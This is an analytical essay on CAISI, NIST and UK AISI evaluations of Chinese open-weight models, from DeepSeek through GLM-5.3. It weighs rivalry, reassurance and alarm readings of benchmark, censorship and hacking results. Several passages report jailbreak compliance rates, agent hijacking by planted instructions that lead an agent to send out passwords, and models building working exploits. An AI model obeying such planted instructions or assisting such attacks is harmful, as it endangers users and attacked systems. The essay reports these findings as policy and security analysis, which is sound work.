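CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and the American reference models with 8 percent. CAISI tested R1-0528 as DeepSeek released it, and Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

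NIST included adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, despite the rise of nearly 1,000 percent in downloads. Use can grow quickly and still be lower than a competitor's, but the evidence on which side was ahead is mixed. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. This was about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. But CAISI's December figures imply that gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads on Hugging Face in its first month as R1 had in its own.

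### "American vs. adversary AI"

In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". According to Tom's Hardware, he repeated this on X the next day and added that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security".

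CAISI's own language was more careful than Lutnick's. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted disclaimers from the report that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model does not "assert their superiority over any other model". Lutnick did assert that kind of superiority. He also generalized from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made every foreign model in the report, to "foreign AI", a category that includes French and South Korean models.

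Readers in Washington used the findings much as the rivalry view would predict. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the report would bring more bipartisan support for his bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the company whose telecoms equipment Washington has long urged its allies to keep out of their networks.

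Jack Burnham, a China analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), drew a different lesson from the same report. In FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), he emphasised how close DeepSeek had come to American models in science and mathematics and how much it had improved on its earlier models. CAISI's scores support the second point, since R1 solved 25 percent of SWE-bench Verified and V3.1 solved 55 percent. Burnham concluded that export controls were insufficient and that Washington should widen them and enforce them better. Readers of the report thus used DeepSeek's weaknesses to argue for keeping its products out and its strengths to argue for restricting its supplies, and it is hard to think of a result that would have led them to recommend less competition with China.

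### The critics' case

The bluntest critic was Hartford, a developer of open models, who called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He acknowledges an interest in the matter, since he makes models with their refusals removed. He mainly objects that the report blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to servers in China, and running the downloaded weights, which sends DeepSeek nothing. He argues that the report counted downloads as a sign of spreading risk, although downloading avoids the risk that most people have in mind. He adds that CAISI found no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. NIST's summary of the findings mentions none either, although the Action Plan had directed CAISI to consider backdoors.

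Hartford is right about the data, but his argument does not answer the hijacking results. He suggests that readers run DeepSeek's weights locally and watch their network traffic stay at zero. That works for a model that only answers questions, but a hijacked agent can use its email account or command line to send passwords to a criminal, even from a computer that has no connection with China. The danger to the user is real, but it benefits any attacker who can plant an instruction, not necessarily Beijing. "Adversary AI" is a poor description of this problem, which is closer to a security flaw.

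Hartford has a stronger point about the choice of tests. CAISI asked American models about Chinese talking points but asked no model about American ones. It also used private benchmarks that outsiders cannot rerun. MeriTalk noted that the American models did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. But Hartford is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because one of the four American models was gpt-oss, which he himself calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak".

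Hartford asks readers to imagine that China had published an official report calling Meta's open-weight Llama models a security risk because they were vulnerable to jailbreaks. He says Americans would have called the report protectionism. Whether Washington would accept the same method from China is perhaps the fairest test of the rivalry view. Washington could accept the measurements in such a report but would probably still resent a Chinese minister's announcement that American AI was dangerous.

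Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government seems to have responded publicly to CAISI's report. Beijing did respond in 2026 to a joint US intelligence advisory that accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, meaning that they trained their own models on the American models' outputs. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength and told Washington to stop making accusations. Her reply is only a rough guide to what Beijing thinks of CAISI's tests, because a government has more reason to deny an accusation of theft than to dispute a benchmark score.

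### Scoring party narratives

The finding that best fits the rivalry view is that, according to NIST, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American models. No standard test for this existed, so CAISI built one. It consisted of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The security news site iHLS reported that CAISI asked the questions in both English and Chinese.

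CAISI defines its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answer to a question agrees with. Suppose CAISI has listed four talking points for a question about Taiwan, and the model's answer agrees with one. That answer scores 25 percent. If the model's answer to a second question agrees with none, its average is 12.5 percent. A low score can therefore come from a few answers that follow the party line closely or from many that follow it slightly.

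The score also depends on what CAISI counts as a talking point, and it seems to treat refusals leniently. CAISI calls the results "censorship" rates, but on the plain definition, a model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would score zero because it agreed with no talking points, even though most people would call that refusal censorship.

Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with the party 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. V3.1 was therefore roughly four to six times as likely as the American models to agree with the party in Chinese, but only about twice as likely in English. An American business that uses the model in English would see much less of the slant than "four times" suggests. As Ticong points out, CAISI ran the weights itself, so the slant must come from the model rather than from a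 filter on DeepSeek's website.

The gap between languages was wider in Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was level with that of R1-0528, the most censored PRC model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for V3.1.

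Organisations outside the United States have also found a slant, so the finding is difficult to dismiss as an American invention. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes tests in several languages of models from ten China-linked companies and concludes that using such chatbots increases people's exposure to official Chinese narratives. An Estonian report, which the fact-checking site StopFake summarises, found that DeepSeek added official Chinese positions to answers about the war in Ukraine without being asked. When asked about the atrocities in Bucha, DeepSeek added that China had always supported peace and dialogue.

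Their results differ on language, though. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims spread by pro-China sources, including that the United States had cut ties with Taiwan. The models behaved almost identically in English and Mandarin. Ten claims is a small sample, and asking about a specific falsehood is different from asking an open question about history, so both results could be right.

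*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes the most detailed comparison, in which the testing company Vals AI asked models hundreds of questions in five languages and placed each model on a scale from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, made the government look good by Western liberal standards, or sided with government authority. Chinese models were generally more pro-China than American ones, but the groups overlapped. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked as slightly more pro-China than Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation.

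Both Chinese and American models mostly gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Ozerov notes that this agrees with an earlier finding that models describe countries with little press freedom more favourably when asked in those countries' languages. Some of the gap that CAISI measured may therefore come from training text, which in Chinese includes a great deal of state media, rather than from a developer's deliberate choice. The larger gap in Chinese models still needs another explanation, and Chinese content regulations are an obvious candidate.

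Chinese models were also generally less pro-China when told that a company in the United States was using them, or when run as coding agents. Forcing the models to answer only yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and led more of them to reason about what answer the tester expected. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused political questions and often endorsed the official position instead, but DeepSeek's latest model refused often. Vals AI lets readers choose whether to count refusals as neutral, count them as pro-China or exclude them from the score. CAISI reports a single percentage without that choice. It tested the models as chatbots answering political questions, which may overstate the slant businesses would encounter in a coding tool.

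Fine-tuning reduced the slant in some versions of Alibaba's Qwen, but traces could still appear. Ozerov also found that in routine work some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. A user who does not review the output might never notice, so the concern behind CAISI's test is reasonable even if its headline number was crude.

### Where the rivalry view is weaker

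CAISI explains its methods in more detail than a report written only to discredit a competitor would. It published 69 pages on DeepSeek, and its later reports refer readers to them for definitions and procedures. Many of the benchmarks are public, including the mathematics sets that CAISI made itself, so outsiders can check those results on the same weights. Hartford's complaint still applies to the private tests. Their questions are kept secret so that they stay out of training data, which means outsiders can't check the results.

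CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese companies. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable PRC model at its release and relatively uncensored in every language it tested except Chinese. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than an American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* also reported.

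The clearest case is CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model. It also refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it came out, and potentially harder to hijack and jailbreak than other PRC models. Nine months earlier, the security findings had been the most damaging part of the DeepSeek report. CAISI reported the improvement, but also reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models and never refused hacking work presented as an ordinary technical task.

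The GLM-5.2 report has sections on general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, but none on censorship or party narratives. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring centred on five areas of technical ability, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI focused on hacking. CAISI seems to have stopped covering political questions in its published work after K2 Thinking. The tone of its announcements had already changed by December 2025, when NIST released the K2 Thinking results without a statement from Lutnick or any mention of adversaries.

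This is good evidence that CAISI can produce a plain technical report on a Chinese model, but weaker evidence that its purpose has changed. Under the Action Plan, CAISI is to publish its political evaluations only "as appropriate", so it may have continued them in private. Its reports can also influence buyers without hostile language. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter praising CAISI's work on DeepSeek for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

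## The view that the tests reassure

According to the reassurance view, a state fears a rival more when it cannot tell how strong the rival is. Testers can reduce that uncertainty by measuring a downloaded model themselves, without relying on anyone's claims, and their measurements correct inflated ones. The view also holds that a government that then knows it is ahead has less reason to rush and can take more time to make its own AI safe. This argument does not depend on CAISI's motives, because a government that tests a rival's models for selfish reasons may still come to understand them more accurately.

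No one seems to have made this whole argument about CAISI's tests, but scholars of arms races, writers on confidence-building measures and supporters of open models each hold parts of it.

### Who holds which part

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI could leave states unsure about the balance of power and afraid that rivals will overtake them, which would be destabilising. The missile gap of the 1950s is an example. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) retells this story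 and that of Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Confidence-building measures are meant to prevent such mistakes. A CNAS (2021) report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre notes that states can adopt them alone as well as by agreement. Two years later, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on measures suited to large AI models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's conclusion that access to accurate information generally favours stability. The workshop recommended system cards, in which developers describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. But a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do, and outsiders can rarely check a card because they cannot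 get the model. Shoker and colleagues noted an exception for companies that release their models openly.

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper build on that exception in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). They write that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model, so "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed". They cite CAISI's tests as a sign that Washington and Beijing have similar worries, and propose a joint technical working group that could lead to shared standards. They also warn that both sides may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar point about companies, that outside researchers who hold the weights can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour.

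Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as US companies are ahead. If they slow down by more, he argues, Chinese projects will overtake them. By this reasoning, the exact size of the lead matters, because a government that is eight months ahead but thinks it is two months ahead gives up six months that it could have spent on safety.

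### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its test results five weeks later. CAISI found that K2 Thinking was the most capable model from any Chinese developer at its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Thinking solved 56.2 percent of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.8 percent for V3.1. The two were 0.3 points apart in general knowledge. On Cybench, one of the two hacking benchmarks, both solved 40 percent, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. GPT-5 was no longer new by then, so the latest American models were presumably further ahead.

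This could reassure an American official who had heard only that China had a new leading model. Some other scores were less reassuring. On CVE-Bench, the other hacking benchmark, K2 Thinking solved 50.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 36.7 percent for V3.1, which cut the gap with the best American model in the comparison from 30 points to about 16. K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics competitions, 93.1 percent to 91.8. CAISI took the release as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry, because more companies were now producing models as good as the country's best. However, few people had adopted the model. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

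### Two months or eight

The best evidence for the reassurance view comes from the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI compared its own results with the developer's. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's figures made V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results on individual tests explain most of the difference.

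| Test (percent) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
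| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

On the five science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro either beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it. Anyone who saw only those rows would agree with DeepSeek's figures. On the tests in the last three rows, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39. DeepSeek's report included none of those three tests.

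One possible reason for the difference is that V4 Pro was trained on public questions. PortBench and this part of ARC-AGI-2 are held out, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The two software tests fit this explanation, as V4 Pro was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but 34 points behind on PortBench. Yet CTF-Archive is also public and shows the widest gap, although V4 Pro's score there is an estimate. V4 Pro may instead be worse at long tasks, since breaking into a program or rewriting a whole tool takes many correct steps in a row.

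The GPQA-Diamond scores are also close partly because the test has become easy. V4 Pro missed 10 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 missed 4 percent, so V4 Pro made about two and a half times as many mistakes. The ratio is about the same on PortBench, where V4 Pro fell short of a perfect score by 56 percent and GPT-5.5 by 22 percent, and on ARC-AGI-2, where the shortfalls were 54 and 21 percent. The GPQA-Diamond ratio is the least certain because it depends on so few mistakes, but it shows how a real difference between two models can look small when both nearly master a test.

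Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the best models. The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of the benchmark scores that DeepSeek published, not a claim by DeepSeek. CAISI's estimate of the lag was two to five months longer than DeepSeek's own.

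### Whether a known lead calms a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine the last step of the argument with a mathematical model in which two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each state starts with some capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Whatever it puts into safety is subtracted from its performance in the race, and the better performer is more likely to win. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

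The leader's choice depends on Δ (delta), the gap in capability between the two, and on η (eta), a number up to 1 that measures how much each state would mind the other's victory. Suppose that both know the gap and that the better performer is certain to win. The leader then chooses:

s = Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1

If η is 0.9 and the gap is 0.09, the leader sets safety at 0.1, and the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten. A gap of 0.45 raises safety to 0.5. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the leader takes no risk. Knowing the gap therefore makes the race safer when the lead is wide, as the reassurance view predicts, but more dangerous when the lead is narrow.

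Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged over all the possible gaps and found that states took fewer risks if they knew each other's capabilities than if each knew only its own. The exception was a race in which a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. AI could become such a race if a leading system began to speed up the research that produces its successors, and eight months might then count as a narrow lead.

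A state that learns its rival is close may speed up its own programme, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent. Afterwards he gave it priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik.

Even the missile gap supports the reassurance view less than it first appears to, because most of the American build-up came after the United States learned that it was far ahead. It had 40 missiles when it learned the true Soviet figure in 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965. The government may have planned some of those missiles earlier, but it kept building after it knew the Soviet figure.

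Uncertainty can also restrain states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. States that are sure they can build it race harder, while moderate doubt leaves more room for a mutual pause because neither side knows it could win. This doubt is about the technology rather than the rival, but a published test can reduce doubt about both by showing how far behind the rival is and how fast AI in general is improving.

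### The side that is behind

A test result that reassures Washington may worry Beijing, and models of technology races disagree about how a state behaves when it learns that it is losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a lagging state does not use a risky technology before it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or that the two states are only moderately hostile. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Stafford and his co-authors that a wider gap increases the danger when hostility is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model, a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, so in that case it is not enough for the leader alone to relax.

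*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little experimental evidence on the same question. It analysed the choices of 338 people who had played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The unsafe option also paid more, but it added to a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players who were ahead chose it less.

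That would mean news of a gap calms one side and provokes the other. The result is fragile, though. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether the size of the risk or players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and the data supported neither hypothesis. They looked at race position afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of their full analysis. An opponent's unsafe move in the previous round predicted players' choices more reliably. They also did not vary what players knew about each other, so the experiment cannot show what an outside test would change.

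### How long the comfort lasts

Tests can reassure people only if the results come out before people react. R1 briefly sent US stock markets tumbling in January 2025. CAISI's first report on DeepSeek came eight months later, but it published its evaluation of V4 Pro about a week after that model's release. McGuire wrote that V4 had met with "a more muted reaction" than R1, but testing may not be the reason. He and his two colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations wrote within days of the release and did not mention CAISI's evaluation. All three already believed that the United States was ahead, and two of them put the lead at about seven months. CAISI's result confirmed their view but probably did not cause it.

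It also aged quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eleven weeks after CAISI's report on V4 Pro. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reported that K3 scored only three points below the top American model on one widely used index. NIST published new charts within a week, but they were preliminary. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail had fallen to four to seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025. An eight-month lag describes one model on one date, so a government that is reassured by it has to keep testing.

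Repeated tests may not reassure people either. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, says evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington have kept saying China is catching up. She thinks the anxiety is largely psychological, and that people look for evidence that confirms it. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. McGuire's response to V4 illustrates this. He accepted that the American lead was holding and argued for tighter controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools so that the lead could grow from months to years.

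Other worries have little to do with how close a model is to the frontier. Horowitz, one of McGuire's two colleagues, co-wrote the CNAS report on confidence-building measures. He thought the performance gap was the wrong thing to ask about, because countries gain power from AI by using it, and cheap open models spread easily. A test that puts V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier therefore does not ease his worry.

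### What the tested side gains

The Open Skies Treaty, which Shoker and colleagues mention as a model of verification, let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. Each state agreed to be observed in return for observing the others. CAISI's tests involve no such exchange, so China has to rely on other sources to learn about American models.

Chinese developers get some benefit from the tests. They receive a free, detailed account of their models' weaknesses from a well-equipped laboratory, and sometimes a favorable finding. Z.ai, for example, could show cautious customers CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack than other PRC models.

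The Chinese government would benefit only if the tests made Washington calmer. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that mutual suspicion makes miscalculation more likely, because one side can mistake the other's technical failure for a deliberate act. Accurate American knowledge of Chinese models might reduce that risk. It might equally persuade Washington that its export controls are working and should be stricter, as it persuaded McGuire. Beijing also has reasons to distrust transparency in general. After the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary during the spy balloon crisis of February 2023, some researchers told the press that the military regarded such measures as "disadvantageous".

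## The view that the tests give cause for alarm

The case for alarm is based on what a Chinese model can do and who can use it, rather than on the lag behind the best American models that reassures other readers of the tests. A model four months behind still gives everyone who downloads it roughly the abilities the leading closed model had four months earlier, without that model's filters and monitoring. UK AISI writes that publishing the weights of such a model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

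Much of the evidence comes from government tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 between July and September 2026. Nearly all of it concerns hacking, and UK AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its results.

### GLM-5.2

Alarm about GLM-5.2 began before CAISI had published anything on it. On 25 June, nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers feared the model would make advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to obtain. It described GLM-5.2's agentic abilities as rivalling those of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at roughly half the running cost.

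Anthropic was then letting only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, its model with the most striking hacking abilities. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that people were worrying about the wrong model. He describes criminal hacking as dependent on an economy of brokers who sell access to networks, people who move the money, and markets for tools. No single difficult task holds most of this economy back, so he thinks it could be transformed by an agent that criminals can run in private and use for many tasks. If he is right, a model can do a great deal of harm without being as capable as the most advanced ones.

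CAISI's assessment, finished on 8 July, supported some of this alarm and contradicted the rest. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it, while its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it. But it was well behind the newest American models in hacking. It solved 39 percent of the capture-the-flag puzzles in CTF-Archive, against 48 percent for Opus 4.8 and 71 percent for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, it scored 21 percent, against 38 percent for Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

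Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so anyone who wanted to know how GLM-5.2 performed in these areas had to rely on outside testers. The government's results were less alarming than the press coverage.

The findings on safeguards were less comforting, because GLM-5.2 helped to build attacks whenever the user did not state a bad purpose. Its safeguards would therefore mainly stop criminals who disclose their intentions. But stricter refusals would also hinder security staff, who build attacks to find out whether flaws in their own systems matter.

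Its biology safeguards were weaker than those of the American models but stronger than those of the other PRC models. CAISI did not check whether the model's answers were correct, so the result does not show how much anyone could gain from them.

The best security result was for resistance to hijacking. When CAISI's automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. This resistance protects an honest user whose agent reads an email containing malicious instructions, but it doesn't stop a user from attacking someone else with the model, which is the danger that worries people most about open weights.

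### The time that defenders have

According to UK AISI's July analysis, when a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, defenders with access to it can use it to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model reaches the same level. UK AISI estimated that this lag had fallen from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months. A month earlier, Andrew Strait, a senior official there, had estimated five to seven months and suggested that open models could soon match Mythos, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

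The lag has probably shrunk, but the evidence is weaker than the two ranges make it seem. The ranges overlap, the older one comes from internal tests, and the newer one is based on two open models. GLM-5.2 kept up with closed models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels in UK AISI's short hacking tasks, but only eight of the 70 tasks are at the expert level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

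Both models did worse on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. V4 Pro fell below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

The open-weight models' low prices add to the concern. UK AISI compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore try many more targets with V4 Pro, or try the same target many more times.

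UK AISI does not conclude from this that anyone should keep Chinese models out. It lists the benefits of open weights alongside the risks and repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should put basic security measures in place and use AI to defend themselves.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Unlike most government warnings about open-weight models, this one came out while the developer could still have changed its plans. NIST's report placed K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models.

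| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran code of its choice on the target | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

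The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's 24 percent is slightly higher than the 21 percent CAISI reported two weeks earlier, so small differences between the reports mean little.

K3 made progress on many of the ExploitBench tasks but never ran code of its choice, the step that lets an attacker take over the target. The leading models did so about half the time, the widest gap in the assessment. On this evidence, K3 could damage a browser component but not take control of it.

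K3's result on the simulated network was more worrying. It completed the whole attack once, which only four publicly released models, all closed, had done before. NIST took this to mean that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. NIST also reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

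K3's average of 17 steps overstates its progress. TechInformed points out that the steps require different amounts of work. The attack begins with reconnaissance and break-ins through web pages, then moves on to stolen passwords, reverse engineering and the corruption of the company's software supply chain. The later stages take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has done much less than half the work.

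One success in ten attempts also gives only a rough estimate of K3's true success rate. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.3 to 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, an attacker who can start again after each failure has a better than even chance of at least one success in seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). In the simulation, the attacker loses only the tokens spent on a failed attempt. On a network with competent defenders, the first failure might set off an alarm and prevent a second attempt.

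### GLM-5.3

Z.ai itself warned on 14 August that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai says in its Hugging Face description, *GLM-5.3*, that every improvement came from post-training, the additional training that turns a base model into a finished product. The company says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and calls it emergent. That word is a little odd, because Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model on security tasks to make it better at finding flaws. Both accounts could be true, since Z.ai says the gains were largest in the later stages of building an attack. It may have trained the model to find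 flaws and been surprised by how well it learned to exploit them.

In the Japanese institute's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. Z.ai achieved this in about two months without a new base model. A published model's score is therefore a minimum, because others with enough skill and computing power can continue the training. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 could not have shown how much more capable further training could make the same base model.

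CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. NIST estimated that the model was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

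The most alarming results come from tests that Anthropic published on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 percent). Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56 (14 percent), a difference well within chance. Only two months earlier, Kimi K3 had completed none of these attacks in CAISI's tests.

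The 410 attempts are presumably ten at each of the 41 tasks. The fifty successes could then come from five flaws that the model can exploit every time, or from more flaws that it can exploit only sometimes, so the 12 percent success rate is not necessarily the share of flaws it can exploit. On a second test, a private set of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 had no successes, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent. Mythos succeeded in 6 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, and Kimi K3 in none.

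Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on current software. In a session with the company's researchers, the model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages. It combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combined two already public flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

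Anthropic is a competitor that sells closed models, wants more regulation and may soon offer its shares to the public. Tom's Hardware notes that it had released two new models days after its chief executive called for a slower pace. This gives less reason to doubt the figures on ability than one might expect, because a company gains little by announcing that a cheap rival almost equals its most closely guarded product. The Japanese results also support the figures.

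Anthropic's commercial interest matters more for the comparison of safeguards, because that comparison includes its own Claude models. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and failed against safeguarded Claude models. As with CAISI's safeguard tests, the comparison holds for someone who runs a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 without added filters, which is the case that causes alarm.

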